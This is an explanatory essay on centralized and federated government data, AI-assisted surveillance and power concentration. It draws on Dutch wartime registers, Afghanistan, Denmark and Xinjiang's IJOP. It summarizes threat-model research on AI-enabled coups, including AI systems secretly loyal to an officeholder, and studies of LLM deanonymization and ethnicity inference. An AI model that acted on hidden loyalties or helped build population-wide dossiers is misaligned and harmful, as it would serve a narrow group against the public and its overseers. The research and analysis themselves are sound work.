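# Centralized and Federated Government Data and the Risk of AI-Enabled Power Concentration

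## Centralized and federated government data, and what AI changes

Governments keep records on almost everyone they tax, pay, license, treat or police. A tax agency holds data on incomes, a health service on diagnoses, and a motor registry on addresses and vehicles, and each usually collected its data for its own work. Data consolidation means combining data from several sources so that someone can view or analyze it as a whole. A government can do this in two ways. In a centralized architecture, also called a warehouse, the agencies copy their data into one store under one controller. In a federated architecture, each agency keeps its own database and answers queries from the others.

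The choice between centralized and federated data affects political power as well as cost, speed and reliability. Whoever can see joined data can use it to find, sort and pressure people, and AI has made such data much easier to use. The question is how far the architecture itself restrains a small group that wants to use government data for lasting control, and how far the restraint comes from law, courts, access rules and officials who are willing to refuse.

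### One income check, done both ways

Take a benefits office that must find out whether an applicant earns too much to qualify for housing support.

With a warehouse, agencies send copies of their data to a central store long before anyone applies. The tax agency might send its income file every night, and the pension and employment agencies might send their own files. Software at the store then matches records that appear to belong to the same person, a step called record linkage. This is easy if the files share a common identifier, a number such as a national ID or Social Security number that marks the same person in many databases. It is harder if the files share only names, birth dates and addresses. When someone applies, the caseworker types in the applicant's number and reads the income off the joined record. The tax agency is not involved in this lookup and may never learn of it. The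 controller of the store keeps the access log, which records who looked at which data, when and for what stated reason.

In a federation, the office asks the tax agency for the data. The request usually travels over a data exchange layer, the shared software and rules that separate databases use to send each other authenticated requests and replies. Estonia's X-Road is one example. The tax agency's system checks that the office has the authority to ask, looks up the applicant in its own live database, and can reply with the whole tax return, a single figure, or only a "yes, below the limit". Both sides can log the exchange. If the office also needs pension and employment income, it can send three requests. Alternatively, the government can build a federated search, which sends one query to several databases and looks to the caseworker just like searching a warehouse.

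The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights nonprofit, emphasized this resemblance in a July 2026 technical guide, *What Is a Database?* According to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, CDT found that a federated system can provide much of the same functionality as a centralized one, and so raises similar concerns about privacy, civil liberties and security. The guide appeared while critics were accusing the Trump administration of building a "master database" on Americans, a description the administration disputed. CDT responded that the choice of model does not remove the underlying risks, whatever the system is called.

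CDT acknowledged that agencies store, control, update and withdraw data differently under each model, and the income check shows why.

| | Warehouse | Federation |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | One store holds copies from every agency | Each agency holds its own data |
| Control | One controller sets access to everything | Each agency decides which queries to answer |
| Updating | A copy is as old as the last transfer | The answer comes from the live record |
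| Withdrawal | The controller must delete copies it already has | The agency stops answering, though others keep any replies they saved |
| Breach | One break-in can expose the whole store | A break-in exposes one agency's data, plus whatever its accounts can query elsewhere |

An agency's ability to withdraw its data may matter most for questions of power. Suppose the head of a health agency concludes that the police are misusing patient records. In a federated system she can cut the connection the same day, whereas with a central warehouse she has to ask its controller to delete the data, and the controller may be the one misusing it. The federated system's advantage shrinks if the police have saved the results of earlier queries, and it disappears if a minister can order her to keep the connection open.

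Some definitions of federation assume more protection than separate storage provides. WestEd's *Technical system design*, a guide to the systems American states use to track students from school into college and beyond, describes a federated system as one that links agencies' data only for approved purposes. This definition includes a legal restriction in a technical term, but a government can keep ten separate databases and approve every purpose, or run a single warehouse under strict rules. WestEd adds that states now build systems with both centralized and federated components, so a system's label is a poor guide to what anyone can do with it.

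### What a stolen account can reach

According to MeriTalk, CDT believes that every additional way into the data raises the chance of exposure through human error or a software flaw. A large central store may also draw more attacks, since a successful one yields more data. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a right-leaning think tank, likewise objects that federal consolidation creates a "single point of failure" and turns many separate targets into one valuable target.

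In a hypothetical case, ten agencies each hold one record on each of the same one million people, for a total of ten million records. A thief steals the password of one caseworker whose account can look up anybody.

If the data is in a warehouse and the account can export files, the thief can take all ten million records in one download. If the data is in a federation with open search, the thief has to search for one person at a time, and each search returns ten records, one from each agency. A script that sends ten queries a second would cover all one million people in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. If the federation caps each account at 100 queries a day, the thief gets 1,000 records a day and would need 10,000 days, or about 27 years, to collect everything. If the caseworker's queries also go to only one agency at a time, the thief gets 100 records a day.

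| System | Records after one day | Records after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse with export | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Federation, open search | 8,640,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Federation, 100 searches a day across all ten agencies | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Federation, 100 queries a day to single agencies | 100 | 3,000 |

The cap on lookups provides nearly all the protection in this example. A warehouse that blocked exports and allowed 100 lookups a day would lose 1,000 records, the same number as the capped federation. Separate storage helps against an intruder who copies a whole database from the inside, because breaking into one agency yields one million records instead of ten million.

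Federation may also help against a government that wants to remove the cap on queries. A single controller can lift the cap on a central warehouse, but where ten agencies each set their own limit, all ten have to agree or someone needs the legal power to overrule them. Even a cap that holds protects the population much better than it protects any particular person, because one hundred queries are enough to look up the judges of a supreme court and the editors of the main newspapers in a morning.

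### The case for joining data, and the case for keeping it apart

CDT accepts that limited, targeted sharing between agencies can cut paperwork, improve coordination of services and help prevent fraud and waste. In the housing example, the applicant no longer has to collect payslips, and the office notices a second job that the applicant forgot or concealed. A mismatch between two agencies' records can also reveal an old mistake, such as a wrong birth date. The National Academies' *Toward a 21st Century National Data Infrastructure* (2024) describes how statistics also benefit from "blended" data, combined from existing sources, which permits analyses that no single dataset could support and makes results more accurate, detailed and timely.

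Much of this requires less joining of records than it first appears to. The income check needs one figure about one person who has asked for something. A statistical study needs many records at once, but its readers don't need the names. Neither task requires letting officials open a combined file on any citizen at will, which is what critics mainly fear.

The ACLU (2025), the American civil liberties organization, warned that an executive order from President Trump on data consolidation would enable centralized dossiers on nearly everyone in the United States and bypass the inter-agency firewalls that prevent misuse. *Government Databases*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, explains that combining databases can reveal details of a person's life that no single database contained. For example, a pharmacy claim, a change of address and a new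 name on a school form mean little separately, but together they may show that someone has left a violent partner and where that person now lives. EPIC also points out that contractors often have access to federal databases and face less oversight than the agencies do.

Most of the criticism concerns repurposing, the use of data for something other than the purpose for which an agency collected it. Many privacy laws forbid this without separate legal authority, a rule known as purpose limitation. CDT holds that the risk grows with the distance between the old purpose and the new one, as when people provide data to get a benefit and the state then uses it for immigration enforcement, surveillance or intimidation. Repurposing can harm even a government that cares little about privacy. As StateScoop's *Governments must consider risks to privacy, civil rights before consolidating data* summarizes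 the guide, it can discourage people from claiming benefits, using services and paying taxes. If people stop filing taxes, tax records become less useful for catching fraud.

Joining two files can expose a mistake in one of them, but it can also spread the mistake to every agency that reads the joined record. CDT therefore asks for procedures to find and correct errors. It also asks for a defined purpose for each sharing project, collection of no more data than that purpose needs, access controls, and cross-agency oversight of any AI used on the data.

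Few people on either side would forbid an income check. They disagree about whether a narrow permission will stay narrow, especially after a change of government, and technical design alone cannot settle that question.

### Power concentration

Misuse of data ranges from a clerk looking up a neighbor to a state hunting its opponents. Power concentration is the extreme end of this range, where a small group gains control over a state or society that others can no longer check or reverse. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, written for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which a handful of people end up making all the important decisions about the future because AI does the work for which rulers once needed many people's cooperation. She writes that a group might gain this power by using AI to seize existing institutions, by growing so rich that institutions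 no longer constrain it, or by damaging other people's ability to understand what is happening and organize against it.

This kind of rule could last longer than an ordinary dictatorship. Hadshar argues that strikes and uprisings would lose their force if machines did the economic and military work. AI systems could also go on governing by a dictator's values after the dictator died. And if one power dominated the world, no foreign rival would be left to threaten it.

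Hadshar also wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden. The paper, from the research group Forethought, deals more closely with the seizure of power. It singles out AI systems built to be loyal to an officeholder instead of the law, AI systems with secret loyalties that outsiders cannot easily detect, and situations where only a few people have access to the most capable systems.

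All of this is a forecast, and Hadshar takes the objections seriously. AI may turn out less powerful than its developers expect. Competition may put similar systems in many hands. Voters, courts and the press have strong reasons to defend the power they have, and almost everyone, including most powerful people, stands to lose if one group wins outright. Countermeasures can also backfire. Closer government oversight of AI companies, for example, makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so. Data controls have the same problem, since a would-be autocrat would benefit from capturing a central office that polices every agency's access.

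Government databases, which are not one of Hadshar's routes to power, matter mainly when a group already holds office and wants to keep it. Such a group benefits from knowing who organizes protests, who is related to whom, and who depends on a payment that the state can stop. Consolidated data makes that kind of control easier, and how much easier depends increasingly on AI.

### What AI changes

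Governments hold much of their information as prose, such as caseworkers' notes, police interviews and letters of complaint. Ordinary database software can search this text for a word but cannot work out who an unnamed person in it might be. Large language models often can. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarized each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users. About 90% of the names it proposed were right, and each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

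In a larger test, the team tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They set the system strictly enough that 99% of its matches were correct, and it found 45.1% of the true pairs. An older technique, which compares fixed lists of attributes such as cities, employers and programming languages, found 0.1%. Searching by similarity of meaning alone found 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from letting a model reason over a shortlist of candidates.

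People who link their own accounts are not trying very hard to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their test profiles were easier than average to identify. Still, a caseworker's note contains the same sort of clues as a forum post (a trade, a town, an illness, the children's ages), often in greater density. Deleting names and ID numbers before an agency shares such notes therefore protects people less than it used to. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports a similar result for AI agents that combine individually harmless clues. Safeguards reduced the problem, but they can also make the agents worse at legitimate work.

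AI also makes it quick and easy to link records that lack a common identifier. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike 2026) describes a linkage program built from freely available models. For each record, the program retrieves the 30 closest candidates by meaning and the 30 closest by spelling, then combines several scoring methods by vote to choose the best match. It needs no hand-labeled examples and matches 1,000 records against a file of one million in about ten minutes on a single graphics processor. At that rate, one processor would need about a week to match two files of one million records each.

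On clean administrative records, such as voter files with names and birth years, the program does about as well as the earlier standard free tools. A country where every file already carries the same ID number gains little from it. The program improves on those tools when the data is messy, for example when names in Arabic, Chinese or Russian script have to be matched to English entries for the same people. So the protection AI weakens most is the lack of a shared ID number, which some countries have relied on to keep their files apart.

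Dasanaike also asked language models to infer ethnicity from names, and the best reached 83.8% accuracy on US voter files, compared with 78.0% for a standard statistical method. The approach extended to religious sects in Lebanon and caste in India. A state can no longer assume that leaving religion or caste out of its registers keeps them hidden.

Linking records with AI introduces its own errors, which become more common as a file grows. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed language models a set of records belonging to one company and asked whether a new record belonged there too. Some of the new records came from a different company with a similar name. When the set grew from one record to sixteen, the rate at which six open-weight models wrongly accepted those records rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points. The largest rise was from 4.5% to 36.8%.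 Two of Anthropic's Claude models showed rises of 24.0 and 22.0 points. A wrong record already in the file also made further errors more likely. With four-record files, the open-weight model with the largest rise accepted another record from the wrong company 55.1% of the time if the file already contained one, compared with 30.8% if it contained none.

Han and colleagues studied French public suppliers, so their figures do not apply directly to people. The effect did not appear in Czech and Bulgarian data, where one record with a full address was enough to identify the company, and a stricter threshold for accepting matches offset much of the harm. If the effect does hold for people, those with the most government records, perhaps because they have drawn benefits for years, are the most likely to have a stranger's debts or convictions wrongly added to their file.

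The remaining change is that AI can reduce the number of staff surveillance needs. Surveillance has always needed people to read, compare and report, and they can refuse, leak or work slowly. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their agent does in minutes what could take an investigator hours. If an investigator needs three hours to identify one anonymous author, a list of one million would occupy roughly 1,700 investigators for a year. At the prices in the experiment, running the agent on the same list would cost one to four million dollars and need a handful of operators.

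No experiment shows that a government has escaped its own civil servants in this way. The argument rests on reasoning like that of 80,000 Hours, that a leader with an AI workforce no longer has to persuade a human one. History suggests that the number of people a leader can command does not alone determine whether they can take power. Hadshar notes that 60 soldiers were enough to depose the president of Dahomey in 1967, since small forces can succeed when others stand aside. The argument still matters when choosing between centralized and federated data, because part of what makes a federation of ten agencies safer is that ten sets of officials might refuse a request. If software at each agency answers queries automatically and one ministry sets the software's rules, that ministry decides for all ten agencies.

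### Anthropic and the Pentagon

This concern became part of a contract dispute early in 2026. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, including on classified networks. On February 26, Anthropic's chief executive named two uses that the company would not permit: fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

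On surveillance, Amodei wrote that the government can already legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but powerful AI can automatically assemble them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life" for the whole population. He argued that if such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

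According to Amodei, the department replied that it would contract only with companies that accept "any lawful use" of their models. In effect, that leaves existing law as the only limit. He said officials had threatened to drop Anthropic, label it a "supply chain risk", and invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, to force the company to remove its safeguards. He refused to remove them, but offered to help the department move to another supplier if it dropped Anthropic.

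The department has a serious argument. Elected governments make laws and courts interpret them, so a private company that decides which lawful operations may go ahead exercises a power nobody voted to give it. Amodei conceded part of this when he wrote that military decisions belong to the department and that it may choose its contractors. The weakness of the "any lawful use" standard is that lawmakers wrote many of the rules when nobody could easily combine the data. Purchased data also falls outside the choice between a warehouse and a federation, because commercial brokers hold it, no agency has to share anything, and an AI system can combine the records when someone asks a question.

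People still disagreed that autumn about whether existing law was enough. In September, the legal scholar Bloch-Wehba (2026) argued in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* that the Privacy Act of 1974, the main US statute on how federal agencies handle personal records, urgently needs wider coverage and an independent overseer.

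## Population registers under different rulers: the Netherlands, Afghanistan and Denmark

Legal limits on data restrain only a government that obeys them, and a register often outlasts the government that built it. Critics of large registers therefore argue that a register is only as safe as the next government that controls it. Their standard example is the Netherlands, where officials built an excellent population register for peaceful purposes and then ran it for the German occupiers, who killed about three quarters of the country's Jews. In Afghanistan, the Taliban inherited their enemies' personnel files in 2021. Denmark, however, has kept a central register of its whole population since 1968 without any comparable disaster.

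### The Dutch registers

Dutch municipalities had kept population registers under uniform national rules since 1850. *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* (Tammes, 2009), a study of how far registration mattered to the murder of Jews, describes how clerks first used bound volumes, then loose family cards, and from 1938 a standard card for each person. Residents had to report every change of address or marital status. The card also showed religious affiliation, including membership of a Jewish congregation. The system was meant for harmless purposes, and *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) quotes a Dutch statistics chief who wrote in 1938 that it would follow each person "from cradle to grave", simplify municipal administration and help social research.

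When Germany invaded in May 1940, the Dutch population register was federated. About 1,050 municipalities each held their own cards, and a State Inspectorate in The Hague supervised them. The occupiers first wanted the German security police (Sicherheitspolizei) to keep a central list of Jews drawn from these cards. Jacob Lentz, the Dutch head of the Inspectorate, advised against it. The cards showed who belonged to a congregation, but the Nazi definition of a Jew depended on the number of Jewish grandparents, and tracing grandparents through older records would take years.

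A January 1941 order required everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to fill in a form and hand it to the mayor. Hardly anyone refused. According to Tammes, many people assumed that the authorities could easily find the information anyway, in government files or the congregations' records. The existing population register thus helped to produce the new register of Jews before anyone searched it. Clerks marked Jews' ordinary population cards with a "J" and clipped a tab to the top, and the mayors sent the forms to The Hague.

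By August 27, 1941, the Dutch central register held 160,820 people, of whom the German occupiers classed 140,552 as Jews. Friedrich Wimmer, the German commissioner for administration and justice, urged the police, courts and civil service to use it. He explained that it would quickly show any change of address because it was closely tied to the municipal registers.

Lentz also designed an identity card, which everyone aged 15 or over had to hold from April 1941 and carry from January 1942. It had a photograph, a fingerprint and a unique number, and the cards of Jews had a large "J". Special ink, glue and watermarked paper made it very hard to forge, according to the Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory*. The Inspectorate kept a receipt for every card, with the holder's photograph and signature, in Kleykamp, a villa in The Hague. Even a forgery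 that looked perfect could be exposed because Kleykamp had no matching receipt.

In the summer of 1942, municipalities in most Dutch provinces had to send new lists of Jewish residents, with exact addresses, to the German office in charge of deportation. Trains began leaving the Westerbork transit camp for the death camps in mid-July. Most Jews either received a summons at the address on file or were at home when the police came for them.

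Checking the records for errors also led to deaths. According to their 1941 forms, 18,886 Jews had non-Jewish spouses. The Inspectorate thought this figure was too high, and the occupiers made couples declare their marriages again. About 9,500 people had done so by late November 1942 and were exempt from deportation. Tammes suggests that thousands more might have qualified for exemption if nobody had counted the mixed marriages.

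Storing the records separately in each municipality gave almost no protection. The central card index took months to compile, so the Sicherheitspolizei ordered municipalities, province by province, to hand over their own lists (Croes 2006, *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*). More than a thousand local offices, all of which took instructions from the same ministry, had a chance to refuse or delay. Tammes read their correspondence with Lentz and found none that sabotaged the registration. When Lentz returned faulty forms to 324 municipalities, the mayors soon corrected them.

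### How much did the registers matter?

Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust at about twice the rate of Jews in Belgium and three times the rate of Jews in France. The figures below come from *The Netherlands*, an essay by the historians Griffioen and Zeller for the Anne Frank House. Other estimates differ by a percentage point or two.

| | Jewish population | Deaths | Death rate | Deportees arrested by the country's own police |
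|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 104,000 | 74% | 1 in 4 |
| Belgium | 66,000 | 25,000 | 38% | 1 in 6 |
| France | 320,000 | 80,000 | 25% | 2 in 3 |

Seltzer and Anderson argue that the registers and identity cards played an important part in the capture of Dutch Jews and Roma. They note that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registering. Croes's data undermine this explanation. Almost everyone registered, and nationally, German Jews were no more likely to survive than Dutch Jews, although Jews of other foreign nationalities were.

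Croes also objects to the larger claim, arguing that registration made persecution easier but did not doom people. Every municipality registered its Jews in the same way, yet survival rates varied widely. In Winschoten, a town in the northeast, 12% of 430 Jews survived, compared with 52% of 1,264 in Enschede, near the German border. More Jews died where a larger share of the local police was pro-German. Survival was relatively high in the province of Utrecht, where the Sicherheitspolizei left most of the hunt for hidden Jews to loosely supervised Dutch detectives, who let many Jews go, sometimes for money.

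These comparisons cannot measure how much registration added to the death toll, because every Dutch municipality had it. Even if registration had cut everyone's chance of survival by a third, Enschede's survival rate would still have been more than four times Winschoten's.

Tammes compared 21 countries and regions that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it. He sorted them by whether the authorities registered Jews before deporting or killing them, and found no significant link between registration and the death rate. Where the authorities registered Jews first, the share who died ranged from 18% in Bulgaria to 92% in Kavala, a Greek city under Bulgarian occupation. In three of the four areas with no registration, it was 90% or more. Killing squads there worked with local helpers who pointed out their Jewish neighbors. This is good evidence that mass murder does not require a register.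 It is much weaker evidence about the role of registration in the Netherlands, where the occupiers tried to avoid open violence and relied on people obeying written orders.

Belgium is a better comparison. It also registered its Jews, with every municipality taking part, but the death rate among them was about half the Dutch rate. In Antwerp, 65% of Jews died, compared with 37% in Brussels. Tammes reports that historians attribute Antwerp's higher rate partly to more careful registration and partly to police who were more willing to help with the round-ups.

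Griffioen and Zeller explain the gap between the Netherlands, Belgium and France mainly by who controlled the deportations. In the Netherlands, the German police had nearly sole control. They deceived Jews by handing out tens of thousands of temporary exemptions and later withdrawing them group by group, so many Jews waited instead of hiding. Dutch networks for hiding people grew only after the strikes of April and May 1943, when most of the victims had already been deported. In Belgium, violent raids drove people into hiding early. In France, the Vichy government's police made most of the arrests, and French officials had enough control over them to stop. From October 1942 the government refused to continue large-scale arrests, largely because of protests from the churches.

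Some historians also cite geography, since the Netherlands had few forests and no border with a friendly country. Griffioen and Zeller give this less weight, because 200,000 to 300,000 Dutch men later managed to hide from forced labor. Croes replies that better terrain might still have saved Jews who found no refuge.

Croes most emphasizes the hunt for people in hiding. He estimates that the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of roughly 28,000 hidden Jews in the Netherlands, or about 43%, compared with at most 8,240 of 30,000 in Belgium, or about 27%. Griffioen and Zeller put the Dutch share closer to a third, because the 12,000 includes people the police arrested for other offenses, such as breaking the curfew.

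The police used the registers, so policing and registration are not really competing explanations. Tammes, who is skeptical of the usual explanation, accepts that the high Dutch death toll seems partly due to the marked cards and current addresses. He notes that police officers in Amsterdam who had these addresses took thousands of Jews from their homes in the evenings. The most reasonable conclusion is that the register helped a determined police force work faster and more cheaply, but that control of the police explains more of the difference between countries.

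### Destroying the records

By 1943 the Dutch resistance was producing false identity cards in large numbers, and any check against the Amsterdam registry could expose them. On the evening of March 27, nine men led by the artist Willem Arondéus entered the registry building, six of them in police uniform. They sedated the guards, tipped cards onto the floor, soaked them in benzene and set off explosives. Sympathetic firemen arrived late on purpose and used as much water as they could.

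Only about 15% of the records burned. TracesOfWar's *Raid on the Population Registry of Amsterdam* explains that many cards survived because they were packed so tightly in their cabinets. Still, the registry was out of use for a long time, and officials who worked with the resistance used the disorder to add false entries, according to the Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam*. The Germans shot twelve people for the attack. Deportations had already been under way for eight months when the attack took place.

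At the resistance's request, six British aircraft bombed Kleykamp on April 11, 1944. TracesOfWar's *Airraid on Kleykamp* reports that the raid killed 59 people, most of them registry staff, and destroyed less than half of the duplicate file. Forging cards and sheltering people became easier, but the Germans had already deported most of their Jewish victims. The last train from the Netherlands to Auschwitz did not leave until September 3, 1944, with Anne Frank's family on board, as Griffioen and Zeller note.

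Communities elsewhere had more success when they acted early. In Copenhagen, the leaders of the Jewish community sent their papers to public archives on September 8, 1943, nine days before German soldiers raided their offices. Denmark had no official register of Jews. When news of the planned round-up leaked, resistance groups took about 7,200 of the country's 8,000 Jews to Sweden by boat. The lack of a register helped, as did the warning, the boats and a neutral country nearby. In Athens, Italian forces destroyed their lists of Jews before withdrawing, and the rabbi refused to supply another. The Germans then ordered Jews to register at the synagogue, and deportations followed in March 1944. Destroying a list delays persecution, but survival depends on what people can do during the delay.

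Deletion also fails if copies exist elsewhere. In April 1946 the Dutch authorities told municipalities to send in their "J" cards for destruction. But many municipalities had kept duplicates of the lists they made for the Germans. Croes and Tammes used these decades later to work out who had survived, but a hostile government could have found the duplicates too.

Leaving sensitive facts out of the register is safer than planning to burn it. Seltzer and Anderson report that the Dutch removed religion from their population register soon after the war and deliberately kept the register decentralized. AI has since weakened the protection that removing religion provides. In March 1942 Lentz asked mayors to search every population card for Jewish-sounding names and relatives of known Jews. Tammes calls this time-consuming and does not know how many mayors did it. In Dasanaike's tests, language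 models inferred ethnicity and religious sect from names, which suggests that a few people could now do much of that work.

### Afghanistan: what the Taliban inherited

The Taliban entered Kabul on August 15, 2021, and took over data systems that the United States and other donors had funded to fight insurgents, prevent fraud and pay public employees. In Xinjiang, by contrast, the same government built the police platform and uses it for control.

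The Afghan Personnel and Pay System was meant to stop commanders from collecting wages for soldiers who did not exist. MIT Technology Review reported that the system held about half a million records on members of the army and police, each with at least 40 pieces of information. These included the names of relatives and of two tribal elders who had vouched for the recruit, so anyone with a soldier's file could use it to trace the soldier's family. Separate biometric systems held fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. The Taliban also obtained some of the handheld scanners that US forces had used. The new electronic national identity card recorded ethnicity.

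The Taliban's best-documented use of the old government's data involves ordinary employment records. In November 2021, Human Rights Watch documented the killing or disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces who had surrendered to the Taliban or been caught by them since August. It found that the Taliban had used the employment records to identify people to arrest and execute. The Taliban had also told former soldiers to register in return for a letter guaranteeing their safety, then used the screening to detain some of them.

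The evidence on biometrics is weaker. Human Rights Watch warned in March 2022 that the Taliban controlled the biometric systems, putting thousands of people at risk. But the Taliban may not be able to search every database they control, and few public accounts trace a particular killing to a match in a captured file. The fear is still reasonable, because Afghan media reported as early as 2016 that Taliban fighters in Kunduz had stopped buses and used a fingerprint reader to look for members of the security forces.

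If the Taliban can run the biometric systems, their victims have fewer ways to escape than people in the occupied Netherlands had. Alice Cohn, a German Jewish artist who worked for the Dutch resistance, saved hundreds of people by swapping photographs and altering details on identity cards, according to the National Holocaust Museum's *Identity Cards and Forgeries*. A former Afghan soldier who buys a new card could still be identified by matching his irises to the old record.

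Seltzer and Anderson describe one way to prepare for a hostile successor. The designers of a sensitive survey kept answers and identities in separate files, and stored the file linking them in a foreign country. This suits research, where nobody needs the names from day to day. A payroll system uses them every month, so its managers would have to hold less information or be ready to cut off access before the government fell. It was a poor choice to keep the names of recruits' relatives and guarantors in a system used mainly to pay wages.

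### Denmark: a central register under democratic control

Denmark's Jews escaped in 1943 partly because no list of them existed. In April 1968, the country created the Central Person Register (CPR), which gives every resident a ten-digit number that starts with the date of birth. The register holds names, addresses, family ties, citizenship and whether someone belongs to the national Lutheran church. Tax offices, hospitals and banks all use the number as a common identifier but keep most of the sensitive detail in their own databases, so the Danish system is a central index to many separate files.

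Denmark's registers have large benefits. A Dane who moves house reports the new address once. Denmark took its 1981 census entirely from registers, without sending out a form. Researchers can follow the health of the whole population for decades, using records that Statistics Denmark has stripped of names and CPR numbers.

A statute sets out what data CPR may contain and who may receive them. Residents can see their own entries and ask to have their address withheld from private parties. An independent data protection agency supervises the handling of personal data, and the courts and the press can expose misuse. These controls did not prevent a failure in 2015, when a Danish health institute posted two unencrypted discs with health data on more than five million people and the post office mistakenly delivered them to a Chinese visa office in Copenhagen.

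Denmark disproves the claim that a central register by itself leads to persecution. It is weaker evidence about what the next controller might do, because no hostile government has taken over the register. Even if Denmark had faced a 1% chance of such a takeover every year since 1968, it would have had about a 56% chance of reaching 2026 without one. Half a century without a takeover is therefore compatible with a risk that many people would find unacceptable. The Danish case does show that the register's benefits arrive every year, while the catastrophe may never come. Anyone who wants to abolish such a register has to argue that the rare disaster outweighs those benefits.

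Whoever controls the data can also change their behavior without losing an election or a war. Seltzer and Anderson describe how the US Census Bureau, under an elected government, helped the army intern Japanese Americans in 1942. The bureau supplied maps showing how many of them lived on each city block and sent a senior official to assist. Before Congress had changed the law, its director was already willing to let defense officials check confidential answers about individuals.

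Denmark is debating a much milder change. In 2025 the government proposed wider powers for PET, the domestic intelligence service, to collect large datasets and analyze them with machine learning. The argument for the proposal is that threats may be visible only as patterns across a great deal of data, which analysts cannot find by looking up one suspect at a time. Civil liberties groups objected that PET would hold and search information about people not suspected of anything. An independent board oversees PET, but searches for patterns are harder to oversee because there may be no named suspect or specific reason to review. Denmark's parliament can widen such powers by ordinary law, whereas Germany's constitution also limits what its legislature may allow.

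## Central control systems in Xinjiang and Russia

Since late 2016, police in Xinjiang, the northwestern Chinese region where most of the country's 11 million Uyghurs live, have subjected almost everyone there to the kind of search that Danish critics fear. Russia has since built a narrower system, a register that joins agencies' records to find men for the army and penalize those who do not report. Russia's register may be the more important model for power concentration because it is meant to need only a small workforce, while Xinjiang's platform needed an enormous one.

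### How the Xinjiang platform works

In July 2009, riots in Xinjiang's capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people. Officials concluded that the police had missed the warning signs. For the Associated Press investigation *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, Kang (2025) interviewed three engineers who worked for the regional government at the time. They said the region's databases were unconnected, so the government set out to combine data from banks, railways, phone companies and other sources in one central database. Officials wanted complete information on every suspicious person and on relatives going back three generations.

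The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) later carried out this idea. A subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor, supplied it, and leaked emails show that Landasoft, a Shanghai company, provided software for it. Outsiders know how it works mainly from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineered it. The researchers had no password and never connected to the servers, so they could see the instructions officials receive through the app but not how the central system chooses its targets.

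Refueling a borrowed car in Xinjiang can lead to a visit from an official. Since July 2016, gas stations there have read license plates at the entrance and required drivers to swipe their identity cards. If the driver is not the registered owner, the platform sends an alert to an official's phone. The official investigates, picks a reason from a menu, such as a loan, a sale or a rental, and records whether the case seems suspicious and needs further investigation.

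Besides gas stations, the platform takes in data from street cameras, checkpoints, electricity records, package deliveries and the visitor systems of schools and housing compounds. "Wifi sniffers" record the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. The app also prompts officials to enter details that these systems don't collect, such as a person's height, blood type, religious status, bank account and relatives, often during home visits that families cannot refuse.

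The national identity number links most of this data to individual people. At checkpoints, the platform can also recognize people by their faces or by their phones' hardware codes, which gates known as "data doors" collect without the owner's knowledge. People can't avoid tracking by leaving their phones at home, because the platform also prompts officials to investigate phones, identity cards and vehicles that have gone "off-grid".

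The system then flags people, some for their own conduct, such as using an unusual amount of electricity or staying abroad too long, and others because of their relatives. For example, a woman can come under investigation because her brother has a new phone number. The app lists 36 types of people for special attention, including those who have stopped using smartphones, who seldom use their front door, or who collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". It also treats 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. Most of the conditions do not mention ethnicity or religion.

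The platform then sends an official the flagged person's name and a description of the problem. The official questions the person or their family, may search a phone, and files a form. The app's code contains three possible orders for people the platform recognizes at a checkpoint: collect information, hold for interrogation, or arrest immediately.

The code of the Integrated Joint Operation Platform suggests a more modest role for AI than James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents, described when he told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists that the platform replaces human judgment with AI. Human Rights Watch found that much of the system seems to consist of simple conditions, such as a rule to investigate if a vehicle's driver and registered owner differ. A leaked briefing from June 2017 used an even simpler condition, which a spreadsheet could apply,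 to list at least 4,122 people who had used the same identity card to open and close an account three or more times (Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command, *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9*, 2017).

Risk scores were often just as crude. According to Kang, administrators commonly used a 100-point scale and took off points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55 years old, or being Uyghur.

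| Step | What happens | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Cameras, meters, gates and officials record people's lives | Machine learning to read faces; ordinary recording for most other data |
| Matching | The platform ties each record to a person | Exact matches on ID numbers and phone codes; machine learning for faces |
| Flagging | A person meets a condition on a list | Mostly if-then rules and point scores, as far as outsiders can see |
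| Investigation | An official asks set questions and files a form | Human |
| Outcome | Officials clear, watch or detain the person | Human, under quotas and orders |

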